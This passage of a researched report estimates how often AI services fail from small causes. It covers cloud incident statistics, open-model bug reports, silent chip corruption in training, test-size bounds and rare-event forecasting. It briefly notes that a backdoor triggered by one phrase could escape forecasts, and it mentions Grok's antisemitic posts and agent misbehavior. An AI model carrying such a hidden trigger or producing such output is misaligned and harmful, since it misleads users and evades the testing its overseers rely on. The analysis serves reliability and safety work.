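| Code bugs | 21.5% | The service accepted a badly formatted training file |
| Customers' use of the service | 14.1% | A customer's inefficient queries overloaded the processors |
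| Operating errors | 12.7% | An operator used expired login credentials |

Plain mistakes in the settings caused more than half of the configuration problems, or 13.1% of all severe incidents. Updates that clashed with other settings caused another 6.4%. The remaining 5.0% came from missing settings or from fixed limits that failed under unexpected conditions, such as a surge in traffic. Not every configuration problem is a small cause, because in a surge the setting may have been reasonable and the disturbance large.

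Chen and colleagues did not record how big each mistake was, but two of their figures allow a rough estimate of how many severe incidents had small causes. Engineers ended 15.2% of the incidents by undoing a change, so at least about that many probably began with one. Configuration problems and operating errors together account for 37.2%. If most of these changes and errors looked minor, small causes were behind between a seventh and a little over a third of the severe incidents. Including small code bugs would raise that share.

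Most of these failures were easy to recognize. In 49.8% of cases the service was slow or partly unavailable, and in 35.7% a model or another resource failed to deploy. Only 14.5% involved bad output from a service that seemed to be working, including 10.7% where the quality of the answers had dropped.

Automatic monitors are poorly suited to finding bad output. People reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in Microsoft's other cloud services. One monitor raised an alarm if more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. At a billion requests a day, more than 1.6 million calls could fail in an hour without triggering it, and a bad answer that arrived without an error wouldn't count as a failure. A more sensitive monitor would find more faults but also raise more false alarms, which already made up 11% of the incidents that monitors reported.

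These data end in February 2024, when nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, so the shares may have changed. The study also does not count attacks separately. One of its examples involves a malicious user who got around a limit on batch size, but most of the others are accidents.

### Failures reported by users of open models

People who run a model on their own machines have a different mix of problems. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 5,302 reports made before April 23, 2025 on the official GitHub pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. They kept 705 in which they could confirm a failure during fine-tuning or use, and two annotators labeled each one independently.

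| Root cause | All 705 failures | 431 crashes | 239 cases of faulty output or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software environment and hardware | 45% | 53% | 29% |
| User's settings or commands | 26% | 24% | 29% |
| Damaged files or number formats | 12% | 11% | 15% |
| Bugs in the model's software | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| Unknown | 3% | 4% | 0% |

The remaining 35 failures were programs that froze or ran too slowly.

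Many of the causes were small. Incompatible versions of software libraries or of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its chips, caused 171 failures, and incorrect settings caused 141, together 44% of the total. In one case, an outdated library left a fine-tuning job stuck at 0% for more than five hours. In another, a very low temperature setting combined with a compressed number format led to an invalid calculation and a crash.

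The faulty outputs more closely resemble the failures that are hard to count. The most common kind was meaningless text, with 94 cases. Bugs in the model's software caused a larger share of these failures than of crashes. About two thirds of those bugs were in the code that handles tokens, such as those that mark where a message begins and ends.

How Yu and colleagues selected reports probably lowered the share of unknown causes, so that small share supports the engineering view less than it seems to. They searched for words such as "error" and "crash", then kept only failures they could confirm. Such a sample would rarely include reports from people who vaguely felt that a model had become worse. The study also cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people ran these models without trouble.

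### Chips that miscalculate

Silent data corruption is easier to count because companies test their hardware for it. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays. It does not give the number of devices behind this estimate or the period it covers. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would contain about 16 faulty ones.

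Meta trained Llama 3 on a cluster of that size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and attributes six to silent data corruption. That is one such event every nine days for the whole cluster, or one per 400 years of operation for a single GPU. With only six events, the true average could plausibly be from one every four days to one every 25 days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a similar estimate from Google of one such event every week or two during Gemini training.

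*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Training stopped 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the rate for Llama 3 was 3.8, so reliability improved. Silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 of the 678 interruptions, or 5.5%. The Llama 3 figure was 1.4%, but it covered only silent corruption, so the higher share does not show that corruption became more common.

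All 37 interruptions came from seven servers, so one defective server can evidently interrupt training several times before engineers find it. Finding one took several hours to several days. The six events in Llama 3 may also have come from fewer than six chips, which would make the estimate even less certain. In one of the later cases, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than ten million.

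ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has published figures for many more training jobs, most of them presumably much smaller. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 148 failures with invalid numbers among 778,135 jobs over three months, or about one for every 5,300 jobs. Some of these failures had causes other than faulty chips. In one month, jobs that used more than 2,000 GPUs had four such failures, three from the infrastructure and one from a user's code.

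These counts cover only errors that stopped a job or that a test detected, so they miss wrong numbers that look plausible, such as those that gradually changed models' weights in the tests by Ma and colleagues. Nobody has published how many finished models have such changes. Meta warns that a faulty chip can give wrong answers to thousands of users once a model is in service.

An interrupted training run is usually a small failure. Automated systems handled nearly all the Llama 3 interruptions, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in 54 days. More time is lost at larger scale, because in ordinary large-scale training all the GPUs must work at once, so one failure stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. If restarting takes 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) are productive.

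The engineers divided the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its own group restarts, and the others continue. This cut the pause from 10 minutes to 3 and raised productive time to 80%, without any improvement in the chips. Much of the damage from a single failed GPU therefore came from how the engineers had organized the work.

### What a clean test can rule out

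Before a release, developers have to estimate from a limited number of tests how often a system will fail. A fault that affects one in 10 million requests causes 100 failures a day in a service that handles a billion requests daily. A test of 10,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of triggering that fault.

Suppose a system passes all 10,000 tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

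(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

A perfect score therefore still allows up to about 300,000 failures per billion requests. The true rate may be far lower, but this test cannot show it. For any large number of tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Lowering that limit to one in 10 million would take 30 million tests without a failure.

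Even this limit holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Tests without an hour's pause would have missed Claude Code's deletion fault, no matter how many were run. Rewording one question a thousand times also gives much less information than asking a thousand different questions.

The calculation also assumes that a tester recognizes every failure. At Anthropic's initial misrouting rate, a random sample of 10,000 requests would have contained about 80 misrouted ones, but the model often recovered, which would have hidden some of the damage.

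### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers can sometimes estimate the chance of a failure that has never occurred in their tests. They can multiply the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a particular harmful reply to get the chance that it will produce that reply, even if that chance is one in a billion. They can repeat this for many prompts and see how the highest probability grows as they add more prompts.

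Suppose the highest probability of a particular harmful reply is one in a billion among 100 prompts, one in 100 million among 1,000, and one in 10 million among 10,000. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so does the highest probability. If this continues, the worst of a billion prompts will have a 1% chance of producing the harmful reply. Engineers use similar statistics of extremes to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record.

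This method requires test prompts that resemble real ones and a harmful reply specified in advance. The trend must also continue well beyond the data. In the example, the tests covered only a 100-fold increase in the number of prompts, but the trend has to hold for another 100,000-fold increase.

Those conditions suit behavior that becomes gradually more likely across prompts, but many failures with small causes are more abrupt. A backdoor triggered by one phrase may leave no sign in the probabilities for prompts without that phrase, in which case the forecast would miss the backdoor. The method would also miss faults outside the model, such as Anthropic's token-selection fault, which arose after the model calculated its probabilities.

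### Common, rare and unknown

Small mistakes that disrupt an AI service are almost certainly common at large providers. If 1% of Microsoft's incidents were severe and configuration errors caused a quarter of those, the company would have had a severe configuration failure about every three days. The 1% is an assumption, but Microsoft had so many incidents that even a much smaller share would mean several such failures a year. Incompatible versions and wrong settings are an everyday problem for people who run open models themselves.

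Silent corruption is rare on any one chip, but it interrupts training on a large cluster roughly every week or two. There are few well-documented accidents in which a small change caused serious harm outside the company that made it. Grok's antisemitic posts are one of the few that a company has publicly explained. The true number is probably higher, by an unknown amount, because companies can keep such cases private.

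The least certain figure is how often answers get worse without anyone noticing. A provider could measure this by regularly running a random sample of real requests through both the current system and a trusted earlier version, then having people compare the answers without knowing which system produced them. Without such data, one in a thousand and one in a million are both defensible guesses for the share of answers spoiled by unnoticed faults. The share of agent misbehavior that begins with a small cause is just as uncertain.

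Better defenses against attackers would prevent few of the failures that Chen et al. and Yu et al. counted. But most of those failures began in the software and hardware around the model, so they are weak evidence that the models themselves are fragile in normal use.
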